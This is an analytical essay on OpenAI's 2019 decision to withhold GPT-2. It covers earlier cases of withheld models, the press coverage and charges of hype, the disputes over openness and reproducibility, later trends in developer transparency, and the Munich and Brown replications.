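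Academic researchers had also withheld code. *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2016) presented a system that transferred an actor's facial expressions, filmed with an ordinary webcam, onto a person in an existing YouTube video in real time. According to *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, the team chose not to share its code, as did the researchers behind "many other synthetic media systems". Some others released code but deliberately made it hard for non-experts to use. This is weaker evidence than Schmidt's statement because *Reducing malicious use* does not quote the researchers' reasons or date their decisions, and some of the unnamed cases may have come after GPT-2.

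Lyrebird, a Montreal startup, took a different approach with voice cloning. In 2017 it announced software that could imitate a voice from one minute of audio. Scientific American reported that the company demonstrated it with a synthetic conversation between Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. Neowin's *Lyrebird is launching an API to copy anyone's voice* quotes the company's ethics page, where Lyrebird acknowledged that people could use such recordings for fraud or to mislead diplomats. Lyrebird argued that this was a reason to make the technology public, because people would then learn not to trust recordings. It later made impersonation harder by requiring users to speak particular phrases, so that they could not upload recordings of someone else.

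### What was new about GPT-2

These cases show that GPT-2 was not the first AI system a developer withheld for fear of misuse. Google had done so, and said so publicly, by 2011. But GPT-2 differed from the earlier systems in ways that made the decision harder.

The most important difference is that GPT-2 was a general-purpose model. Face recognition identifies people, and its main danger is identifying people who don't want to be identified. OpenAI expected that models like GPT-2 could lead to writing assistants, better chatbots, translation software and improved speech recognition, as well as to spam and fake news. Withholding the weights kept them from everyone, whatever their purpose. Lyrebird could build a safeguard for the one thing its product did, but nobody had an equivalent for a program that could continue any text.

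GPT-2 was also published research. Companies often decide not to sell a product, and Google's customers had no particular right to a face recognition service. OpenAI, however, was writing for scientists who expected to examine one another's work, and it withheld the main model its paper described. The Face2Face researchers may have done much the same with their code, but OpenAI discussed the withholding in its announcement, explained its reasons at length, and asked other researchers to debate them.

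The plan for later release was new too, although it dates from May, not February. Google's cloud division had left open the possibility of offering face recognition someday, but none of the earlier developers is known to have released a series of increasingly powerful versions while watching how people used each one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a precedent: "People will see staged release as an alternative option."

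The record therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that GPT-2 is the earliest known case in which a laboratory published research on a general-purpose AI model and openly withheld the trained model for fear of misuse. Even this is uncertain, because a research group that quietly withheld its model earlier for the same reason would probably have left no trace.

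## Was the announcement publicity hype?

Many AI researchers believed OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 to get attention. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who worked on language processing were mostly hostile. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it private except to generate media hype.

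People who called the announcement hype could mean that GPT-2 was nothing new, that OpenAI exaggerated the risk, or that it withheld the model to get attention. One of these accusations can be true without the others, since a laboratory can sincerely exaggerate a risk or seek attention for a real one. OpenAI wanted publicity and handled it badly, but there is little evidence that it invented a danger to promote a routine result.

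### The press campaign

Before 14 February, OpenAI emailed information about GPT-2 to selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing until a set time. Embargoes are common for research news. Even The Next Web, a technology news site that was scathing about the announcement, called the arrangement "par for the course".

Some journalists also got to try the full model. The Guardian submitted a prompt and got back a believable false story about Brexit, according to IFLScience's *This AI text generator is so terrifyingly good at creating fake news*. The World Economic Forum (2019) recounted that Wired entered only the words "Hillary Clinton and George Soros" and got back political conspiracy theories like those published by unreliable right-wing websites. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, wrote on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers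 he knew of had. He concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up".

The first stories appeared together when the embargo ended. The Guardian ran a column under the headline "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse", and Wired called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". Within days, nearly every news site had a version of the story, many paraphrasing the first few articles. *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says the decision to withhold the full model drew even more attention than the quality of its writing.

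The critics had a strong case. OpenAI had trained a larger version of an existing design on more data, which would normally have interested mainly specialists. Withholding the model turned this into a story about danger. The journalists who tried the model could not easily compare it with other systems, and the researchers who could have done so had no access to it.

Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, called the announcement a "win-win-win for OpenAI" in a tweet that Packt Hub reproduced. He said that the work was good, that withholding the model made it look more important while preventing anyone from replicating it, and that OpenAI got to talk about saving the world. Anima Anandkumar, another prominent researcher, told Jack Clark that other groups were working on similar models and that OpenAI was hyping its own "like it has never been done before".

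The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model. It objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without analyzing them, and had published only a list of bullet points about them. EFF thought a discussion between journalists and outside experts would have been better than just giving journalists the model.

The Next Web thought OpenAI had manipulated the press, "whether intentional or not". Half of OpenAI's embargoed email to the press was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, so readers naturally assumed that the ethics half explained what was wrong with GPT-2. The Next Web also blamed journalists for misleading headlines, though it found most of the reporting "quite deep".

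Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, divided the blame similarly in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the coverage, but could do so only because overworked journalists treat famous laboratories' blogs as a reliable source of stories. When a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had said it wanted to start a discussion, Lipton replied that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle" for a serious one.

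Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had a milder complaint. He told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that he applauded OpenAI's attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". By then his own institute had also used a staged release for Grover, its fake-news generator.

### How "too dangerous" became a quotation

OpenAI's announcement did not call GPT-2 dangerous, but within a day newspapers were reporting that it had. The earliest traceable use of the words "too dangerous" is in Wired, though several outlets published at the same time and another may have used them first. David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, was much more tentative in his interview with Wired, saying "it could be" that someone with malicious intent would be able to generate high-quality fake news.

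The next day, 15 February, the Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) described the software as "too dangerous to make public, its creators say". The first five words match Wired's headline, but the Independent attributed them to OpenAI. On the same day, Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be “too dangerous to release”* (2019) hedged with "may be" but put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, as if quoting someone. The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?* reported that GPT-2 "has been deemed too dangerous for public consumption", without specifying who had deemed it so.

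A headline could be both short and fair, as the Utah broadcaster KSL showed with "This AI is so good at writing that its creators won't let you use it". KSL's article quoted OpenAI's phrase, "concerns about malicious applications of the technology".

OpenAI's critics also spread the phrase "too dangerous to release". Lipton put it in quotation marks when he described Anandkumar's complaint, and treated it as a claim OpenAI had made. In March, Hudek wrote in *Why is there outrage about the OpenAI massive language model?* (2019) that GPT-2's authors had decided it was "too dangerous" to release. By November, the attribution was common enough for the security company Sophos to joke about it in the title of *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019).

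Someone at OpenAI may have said the words to a reporter, but headline writers probably got them by shortening "concerns about malicious applications".

According to The Next Web, OpenAI later said it was withholding GPT-2 because it wasn't sure the model was safe, and had not meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous. Its representatives added that they worried more about text generators in general than about GPT-2. They also appeared with some of their critics on an hour-long program, *This Week in Machine Learning*, which reached far fewer people than the headlines had.

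There is a real difference between "we know this is dangerous" and "we don't know that it's safe," but news coverage was never likely to preserve it. Clark had managed OpenAI's communications before he became its policy director, so the company had someone who could have predicted this. The Independent chose its own wording, but OpenAI was responsible for giving reporters a frightening demonstration and a carefully qualified paragraph and expecting them to give both equal weight.

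### Was GPT-2 new?

The method was not new, and OpenAI did not claim it was. What it called unprecedented was the quality of the text.

Lipton thought that even the text was roughly what researchers should have expected. By early 2018, the Allen Institute had released ELMo, a large language model that improved results on many other tasks, and Google followed it with BERT. In December, a Google team used a Transformer to write piano music that stayed coherent for much longer than earlier attempts, which surprised Lipton, himself a musician. He thought GPT-2 made a similar advance in prose. He called it "science-as-usual", the sort of result he would expect any of tens of equally strong laboratories to produce within a month or two.

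He was right about the direction of research but probably too confident about the timing. Grover came three months later, from a well-equipped group, and nobody published a replication of the full GPT-2 until August.

Specialists also disagreed about how surprising the text was. In March 2019, a researcher who had built a dialogue system recalled in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that he had searched its output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. He would have been moderately impressed if a model had just remembered Jorge Pérez's name throughout the unicorn story. GPT-2's coherence shocked him, regardless of how many attempts OpenAI had discarded. He knew of no other model that came close, though he admitted that he might be slightly out of date. Even Lipton agreed that the samples seemed to stay coherent for longer than previous results.

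GPT-2's record score of about 70% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of ambiguous pronouns, turned out to be less impressive than it looked. In July 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute showed that some of the questions contained accidental clues. For example, a program can work out whether "they" refers to lions or zebras from how often "lions" appears near "predators" in its training text. *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019) reported that GPT-2 scored 51% on a new set of questions without such clues, which is about what guessing would achieve. The result weakens the claim that GPT-2 had made progress in common sense, but it has little bearing on how fluently the model wrote, which is what worried OpenAI.

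The public and specialists also differed on what counted as new. A reader who directed a health communication center at Northwestern University told Lipton that he had published papers on machine learning in the 1980s and still had no idea computers could now produce long, coherent passages. To him, GPT-2 was news even if any of several laboratories could have built it. Lipton accepted that the public should know what AI could do, but thought a "splashy press release" mixed with a poorly explained policy agenda was a bad way to tell them.

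Critics who said GPT-2 was nothing new were right about the technique but mostly wrong about the results. The results are what matter for misuse, because someone who wants to produce fake news doesn't care whether the program that writes it has an original design.

### Did OpenAI exaggerate the risk?

The headlines certainly exaggerated the announcement. OpenAI's own statements are harder to fault. OpenAI didn't estimate how likely or how serious the harm would be, so it made no specific prediction that later turned out to be too high. But EFF was right that, without such an estimate, the announcement fell well short of a risk assessment.

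Some critics thought the underlying risk was real. Lipton had taken it seriously since 2015, when he trained an older kind of neural network to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He objected more to OpenAI's remedy than to its fears, because he didn't see how withholding one model could help when the whole field was heading the same way. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, went further and joked that every new human could potentially generate fake news too, so perhaps people should stop having babies. Fake news wasn't a new problem, as his joke implies, but OpenAI was worried about how little it would cost to produce in bulk.

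People often became more worried after using the model themselves. The Next Web attacked the February coverage and called GPT-2 "impressive, not terrifying". After OpenAI released a larger version, the site published *This AI-powered text generator is the scariest thing I’ve ever seen*, whose author was "legitimately terrified" of what would happen if nobody found a way to detect such text.

Mitchell, a computer scientist, had a similar experience. She thought the headline about an AI "too dangerous to release to the public" was overwrought. Then she prompted the 774-million-parameter model with the false statement that vaccines cause autism. After several tries, it produced a lucid passage claiming that vaccines also cause brain damage and death, and citing two real scientific papers unrelated to vaccines or autism. The passage also contradicted itself by conceding that vaccines may not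 cause autism. Even so, Mitchell wrote that she "began to understand" why OpenAI had hesitated to release the full version.

These reactions are evidence that the text was alarming, but they don't measure harm, and they are the same kind of evidence OpenAI had relied on. They may also explain part of the difference between how the press and researchers responded in February. Reporters had typed in a few words and watched the model make up text about politics, while most researchers had only a few selected samples and a paper reporting modest improvements on benchmarks.

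By November 2019, the large-scale deception OpenAI had described had not visibly arrived. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay in which Clark, then working at Anthropic, looked back on the decision and expressed doubts about the timing. He compared the problem to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but still be unlikely to predict when. According to a longer extract in *GPT2 five years on*, he now preferred policies that would be good in any future to "a confident bet" on one model of the risk. He still stood by the announcement's request that governments monitor AI's capabilities and effects.

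His comments suggest that the charge of exaggeration was partly right. OpenAI was right that cheap, convincing synthetic text would become possible, but it had no good grounds for thinking that GPT-2 would be the first model to cause serious harm. OpenAI mostly avoided saying that it would be, but its decision to withhold the model implied it.

### Did OpenAI do it for attention?

OpenAI wanted attention. It hoped to start a debate about publication, and the senior employee Shevlane calls Cameron admitted that it also wanted to frame the subject before Google did. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI wanted the attention mainly for the issue or for itself.

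There are reasons to suspect OpenAI of self-promotion. Lipton thought it had a history of winning publicity for immature work by stressing safety. His example was New York Times coverage of the unsurprising finding that a program trained with the wrong goal will learn to do things its designers don't want.

OpenAI also had money to raise, which gave its leaders a reason to welcome publicity in February. News reports that month called it a non-profit, but it created a for-profit arm in March, and Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in July. Companies don't normally reorganize in a month, so OpenAI must have been planning the new structure before it announced GPT-2. A skeptical essay from Arrowsmith Press sets these events beside the GPT-2 releases, implying that OpenAI used the publicity to attract investment. But no public evidence shows that fundraising influenced the decision to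 withhold GPT-2 or that the publicity helped persuade Microsoft to invest.

OpenAI also probably didn't withhold GPT-2 to protect a product. It sold no access to GPT-2 and released the full model for free four months after Microsoft's investment. Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says OpenAI had no business model before its later products DALL-E and ChatGPT. However, a company without revenue may need publicity even more than one with customers.

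Karen Hao's reporting is another good reason not to take OpenAI's account of itself on trust. After three days at OpenAI's office, she described in MIT Technology Review a gap between what the company professed in public and how it worked in private, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). She was judging the company as a whole, though, so her reporting does not settle why it withheld GPT-2.

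The evidence of sincerity is stronger. OpenAI staff had helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* a year earlier, before there was a GPT-2 announcement to promote. One of them told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" on publication norms and that acting on them was harder. Cameron said OpenAI had expected the decision to be received badly: "we weren't naive about how badly this would pan out". He said this in 2020, when it was convenient to remember it that way, but OpenAI did have something to lose by annoying researchers, because it needed to recruit them.

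OpenAI also spent nine months negotiating research agreements, studying misuse and building detectors, which is more work than a publicity stunt would have needed after the attention it got in February. But most of this work came after the backlash, when OpenAI had a reputation to repair, so it is weaker evidence of the company's original motives. The license for the small model is weaker evidence still. OpenAI added a request that users behave responsibly and label GPT-2's text, but it did not define "responsibly", and Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce the request.

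OpenAI would probably have faced accusations of hype whatever its motives. Shevlane points out that a powerful new capability tends to bring scientific credit as well as risk, so a laboratory that warns about its own model also seems to be boasting about it. University researchers already resented industry laboratories for marketing their papers better and so winning an outsized share of citations. Many heard OpenAI's warning as another claim to a breakthrough.

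*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an essay about the episode, says that the main response on Twitter and in the news was to call the decision a publicity stunt, but that both select heavily for anger. Some researchers on Twitter supported the decision. Eric Jang, for example, thought it would be worthwhile even if all it did was get researchers to discuss malicious use.

OpenAI could have made the charge of hype much less plausible by letting a few outside researchers test the full model before the announcement, under the same embargo as the journalists. Those researchers could have told reporters how GPT-2 compared with other systems and whether the fears were reasonable. OpenAI could have kept the weights private by giving them access through an interface like the one it later offered its partners. Instead, the only outsiders known to have tried the full model before the announcement were journalists.

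## Why did researchers object on grounds of openness and reproducibility?

Even researchers who believed OpenAI was sincere had reasons to object to its decision. Scientists are supposed to be able to check one another's results, but for most of 2019 few outsiders could run the model described in OpenAI's paper. Critics also thought withholding it would hurt academics more than criminals, that one company should not decide alone who got access, and that secrecy would spread to other laboratories.

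Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hindering reproducibility and science. "What you are doing is opposite of open," she told Jack Clark the day after the announcement, in a tweet that Packt Hub reproduced.

### What could outsiders check?

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, argued for full release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay in The Gradient, an online AI magazine he helped edit. He thought AI was full of broken promises, so researchers needed to be able to examine the code behind an extraordinary claim. Zhang trusted OpenAI not to have invented its results because it had published its earlier work, but he warned that a less honest laboratory could exploit secrecy if it became normal.

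OpenAI could reply that its published paper and small model allowed some checking. An outsider could run the 124-million-parameter model on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and compare its score with the 45.99% OpenAI reported. A match would suggest that OpenAI had measured its models properly, but it would not confirm the full model's record of 63.24%, because the small model scored well below even the previous record of 59.23%.

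| OpenAI's claim in February 2019 | Could outsiders check it with the paper and the small model? | What they also needed |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest model scores 45.99% on LAMBADA | Yes | Nothing |
| Scores rise with size across the four models | Only one of the four points | The three larger models |
| The full model set records on seven of eight datasets | No | The full model |
| On familiar subjects, about half of the full model's samples were reasonable | No | The full model, or many unselected samples on those subjects |
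| Little of the test material also appeared in the training data | No | All of WebText, the training dataset |

Outsiders could in principle have rebuilt the full model from the paper. But OpenAI's previous model, GPT, had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, as Howard pointed out, and GPT-2 was more than ten times as large. A failed attempt would also have been hard to interpret without OpenAI's weights or training code. One independent developer trained a model of the same size that matched GPT-2 "in most technical details" but performed significantly worse, as he reported in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*. Such a result could mean that OpenAI had overstated its scores, that the new training data was worse, or that the developer had made a mistake.

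Zhang's own essay shows how easily an outsider could misjudge the model. He had linked to the wrong page of sample outputs, as Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's first author, pointed out. The essay now carries a correction saying that the unselected samples are much closer in quality to the selected ones than Zhang had thought. He could have avoided some of the confusion by running the model himself.

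Zhang also complained that the paper left out comparisons other researchers would have wanted. OpenAI had not fine-tuned GPT-2, so nobody could directly compare it with systems like Google's BERT, which researchers normally fine-tuned for tasks such as answering questions. Anyone with the weights could have fine-tuned GPT-2 and made the comparison themselves.

Many papers at the time came without code, so GPT-2 was not unusually hard to check. But OpenAI, unlike most researchers who published without code, was asking governments to start monitoring a technology and other researchers to rethink how they published, so it should have met a higher standard of evidence.

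OpenAI later addressed part of the objection. In May it published two million sample texts, which let outsiders judge the full model's writing without hand-picked examples, and from November they could run the benchmarks on the model themselves. They still could not verify how much the benchmark tests overlapped with WebText.

### Who lost access?

Anandkumar thought the decision would mainly hurt people with few resources. She told VentureBeat that it harmed students and academic researchers in marginalized communities while doing little to stop malicious people from replicating the model. Anyone determined enough could work from the large amount of information already public, including OpenAI's own paper.

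Her argument is mostly about money. When a laboratory withholds a model, anyone else who wants one has to pay to train it. A government that wants to spread propaganda can afford this, but a graduate student usually can't. Even Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient, conceded in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that some of the actors who could profit most from misusing GPT-2 were able to build their own. He thought this was a reason to regulate how companies use text generators, and that withholding the model gave lawmakers some time to do it.

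But some potential misusers, such as small-time spammers and lone extremists, have no more computing power than a student, so withholding the model stops them too, at least for a while. Anandkumar's argument is therefore stronger if the main danger comes from governments and large companies than if it comes from many people with little money or skill.

The small model helped students somewhat because it needed much less hardware to run than the full one. OpenAI told VentureBeat that it had considered a partnership program for vetted researchers who needed the full model. Zelikman similarly suggested giving non-profit institutions access under contracts that set out specific research aims. EFF wanted OpenAI to offer academics full access.

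The four partnerships that OpenAI eventually formed allowed some independent research but did little for Anandkumar's students. OpenAI acknowledged this unfairness in its report on the release.

### Would people learn to distrust text?

Zhang mainly argued that publishing GPT-2 would make the public safer. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as chemical weapons and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as deepfakes and doctored photographs. For the most dangerous destructive technologies, he thought society had to restrict both materials and knowledge, because knowing how a nuclear weapon works doesn't protect anyone from fallout.

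Deceptive technologies are different, Zhang argued, because they lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs and be believed because few people then knew that photographs could be altered. When Photoshop gave everyone the same power, people worried about abuse. But Zhang wrote that society was relatively unscathed thirty years later, because everyone knew about Photoshop. Few people would now believe a photograph of Vladimir Putin riding a bear. Zhang expected people to become skeptical of synthetic text in the same way, so he wanted knowledge of GPT-2 to spread as widely as possible.

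He also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. The unicorn story first implies that the animals have one horn and then gives them four. He noted that the story was also an easy test, since nonsense is harder to notice in a story that starts with English-speaking unicorns. He thought none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for a malicious person to use directly.

The Photoshop argument supports publicity more clearly than it supports release. OpenAI had already told the public what GPT-2 could do, and newspapers had repeated it. Zhang answered that few people outside the field read research blogs, while things people build with published code can reach almost anyone. He cited a popular website that shows computer-generated faces and an AI-generated portrait that sold for nearly half a million dollars.

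Zelikman replied that text differs from photographs because people tell each other about the world mainly in words, and a picture usually just supports a claim made in words. A society can therefore become suspicious of photographs with fairly little harm, but becoming suspicious of all writing would harm it much more.

He worried most about astroturfing, which means faking popular support for a cause. His example was the flood of fake comments supporting the US telecommunications regulator's decision to end net neutrality, which were easy to spot because they used nearly the same wording. GPT-2 could write thousands of comments that all looked different. It often contradicts itself, but that matters less in a two-sentence comment than in a long article, so Zhang's criticism of the unicorn story doesn't resolve this worry.

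Zelikman went through several ways of adapting to an internet full of such comments, and found problems with each:

- Websites could verify that every user is a person, but this would threaten anonymity, and people could sell their verified accounts. Twitter had verified only about 0.1% of its users.
- People could listen only to those they already trust, but this would encourage echo chambers and make open forums unworkable.
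- Everyone could write longer and more complex posts, which GPT-2 would find harder to imitate, but few people want to write an essay every time they comment, and better models would catch up.

I expect these harms would have occurred whether or not OpenAI released GPT-2, and Zelikman himself thought someone would probably publish an equivalent model within a few months.

Withholding the model could only gain time, and its value depended on how people used that time. Zelikman said he would have supported a delay of a fixed number of months if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the implications by then.

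Zhang and Zelikman agreed more than the titles of their essays suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and said that if OpenAI considered GPT-2 one, it should commit to a release date. Zelikman called GPT-2 "a good toy example" for starting the debate and wanted some outside researchers to have it. They disagreed mainly about what happens when people learn that text can be fake. Zhang expected people to get better at rejecting lies, while Zelikman feared they would lose the ability to trust strangers who were telling the truth.

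### What did the delay cost?

A delay also holds up useful work. Zelikman quotes Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher, who was sad about the "tinkerers" who could have built applications or companies on GPT-2. Cammarata still thought OpenAI had acted responsibly.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020) gives a more specific example in its summary of a paper by Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley. After the release, a doctor at Imperial College London took just 24 hours to adapt GPT-2 to write accurate scientific abstracts. According to the summary, he or she could have done this much earlier if OpenAI had released the full model at once.

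The example is weak evidence that the delay did much harm. The delay lasted less than nine months, and it mattered here only if the smaller models could not have done the job. GPT-2 also could not check facts, so "accurate" can hardly mean that the findings in the abstracts were true. A program that writes convincing abstracts is useful both to a busy scientist and to someone faking research, and OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 because it had this kind of dual use.

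The harm to research is harder to estimate but may have been greater. Zhang credited AI's rapid progress to how easily researchers could build on each other's work without recreating it first. For nine months, anyone studying large text generators had to use a weaker model, become one of OpenAI's partners or train their own.

### Who should decide?

OpenAI judged the risk, chose the researchers who could examine the model and set the release dates. It thanked eleven people, including outsiders such as the law professor Ryan Calo, for comments on drafts of its announcement, but they had no power over the decision.

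In an open research culture, private laboratories feel social pressure to publish. EFF argued that if OpenAI made withholding work respectable, large companies might publish less, and AI research could come to resemble "an arms race between corporate giants".

Publishing GPT-2 would have only partly prevented this. *Open for Business* (2023), a paper on the political economy of open AI, argues that even the most open AI systems don't give people the resources to build such systems from scratch or to run them cheaply at scale. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (July 2026), Yoav Artzi says he thinks open development helps academic research, but notes that while open-source software relies on volunteers' labor, training a model also requires somebody to pay for a lot of hardware and energy.

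This weakens the argument for release but doesn't refute it. A university that can't afford to train GPT-2 can still learn a lot by studying a finished copy. Zelikman thought the law should decide. He didn't think AI researchers could regulate themselves, because some organization will eventually do anything that is legal and profitable.

### Did secrecy spread?

Zhang ended his essay by hoping that 2019 would not be the year machine learning turned from an open field into a closed one. OpenAI, at least, became much more closed over the next four years.

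OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, in 2020. People could use the model through a paid online interface, and that September Microsoft announced an exclusive license to it. The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* called the license troubling. An essay in Reboot points out that OpenAI had cited safety when it restricted access, and that the restriction proved to be "a lucrative business decision". Critics of the GPT-2 decision had feared this, because a company that charges for access has a financial reason to judge its model too risky to publish.

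In March 2023, OpenAI went further with GPT-4. Its 98-page report gave no details of the model's size, design, training data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, as quoted by VentureBeat. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) drew attention to the passage. His complaint that OpenAI disclosed nothing about its training data went viral.

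William Falcon, who ran the AI company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that OpenAI had every right to protect a product from imitators. But he objected to OpenAI presenting its GPT-4 report as research, because nobody could validate the benchmark results. He guessed that OpenAI mostly wanted to stop people from copying GPT-4, though he thought it cared about safety too. Outsiders had no good way to tell the two motives apart, because withholding the details served both.

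GPT-2 looks fairly open compared with GPT-4. In 2019, OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but described the model's design, its size and how the data had been collected. For GPT-4, it withheld those details as well as the weights. The GPT-2 decision may have made it easier to cite safety as a reason for secrecy, but commercial pressure explains the later change better. By then OpenAI was selling access to its models, and it cited competition as a reason for withholding the details.

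Other companies also became more secretive. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, reported that Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, had gone to Washington to warn that academic researchers would be left behind without billions of dollars of investment. In 2019, Clark had defended OpenAI against Anandkumar's complaint that the company was hurting academic researchers.

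### How much do developers disclose now?

The most systematic measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 41, and that OpenAI's had fallen by 14 points. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

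The fall is partly due to changes in the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the questions that year and raised the standard for several of them. The 2025 average was also slightly higher than the 2023 average of 37, so the scores do not show a steady decline. The researchers assessed OpenAI on its o3 model, so the scores predate the 2026 models.

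Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI, Google and four other companies no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, all of which OpenAI had published for GPT-2. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, whereas Radford and colleagues had at least published a measurement of this overlap for GPT-2.

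Legal requirements have had limited success so far. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. Of the five summaries the researchers could review, mostly from open-source developers, four passed. Small teams had managed to publish summaries, so the large companies cannot easily blame cost.

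Many developers now publish weights, the main thing OpenAI withheld in February 2019. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can run and alter these models, as they could with GPT-2 from November 2019, but they can't fully check what the models were trained on.

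## Could one laboratory's withholding work when others could rebuild the model?

Keeping GPT-2's weights private could not stop others from training a similar model. Students at two universities tried within months of the announcement. One student decided not to publish his model, which turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2. The other students published theirs in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

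### The Munich replication

On 6 June 2019, Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, wrote that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

Leahy had no funding and had taught himself machine learning. According to his technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he had never worked with a Transformer before. He spent about 200 hours on the project, and €600 to €800 on building the dataset, testing the code and running experiments. He got the expensive part, computing power, for free through a Google program that lent researchers its specialized AI chips. When he told the staff he was running short, they usually gave him more. Training took about a week on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's.

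He had to guess at parts of the method because OpenAI had not published its training code. He was unsure, for instance, how OpenAI had set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. He used a different algorithm to make those changes because the usual one needed more memory than his chips had. He also gathered his own Reddit links and made an educated guess at how OpenAI had joined the documents together.

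In a long essay published the same day, Leahy disagreed with OpenAI about the danger. He thought releasing the model might help people learn to cope with misinformation. He distrusted relying on detection software, because people would then be trusting a machine instead of their own judgment. But he asked for counterarguments and said he read every reply. Many people who replied, perhaps most, supported publication.

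Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked with Leahy for about an hour. He learned that OpenAI had debated its decision more than the announcement suggested, and Clark told him about the model's possible dangers and a little about how intelligence agencies work. Leahy still wasn't convinced, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. On 13 June, a week after his first post, he announced that he would keep his model private.

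Leahy stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he now made an argument about precedent. He wrote that someone would eventually create something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. If they ridiculed colleagues who delayed a release, competition would lead to a race to the bottom. He concluded that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns, even those that turned out to be wrong. This argument, which is close to OpenAI's argument for a rehearsal, persuaded Leahy even though the argument about misuse had not.

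On the same day, Leahy reported in the *Addendum* that his model was far weaker than OpenAI's. He had established this with OpenAI's help. He gave both models' perplexity on three tests (lower perplexity is better).

| Test | OpenAI's full GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

The record on LAMBADA before GPT-2 was 99, so Leahy's model did worse on that test than the best system of the previous year. He missed this at first because he had made several mistakes in measuring it, such as letting test passages mix with the training data. He doubted that the model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

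Leahy kept the model private anyway. He thought somebody might save computing power by improving it instead of starting from scratch, and that publishing it would undermine his argument. But the model was so weak that he gave up little by withholding it, and doing so did little to protect the public. The episode is reasonable evidence that researchers can persuade one another, but it is weak evidence that anyone would hold back a good copy. OpenAI was also lucky that Leahy gave it more than three weeks' notice instead of simply uploading the weights.

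### OpenGPT-2

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for anyone to download (*OpenGPT-2*). Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modeling.

The Brown students avoided Leahy's main difficulty by starting from the published code for Grover, the fake-news generator. Grover's developers had trained their model on a similarly large collection of text, so the students could reuse most of its settings. They mainly had to change what the model learned to predict, so that it matched GPT-2.

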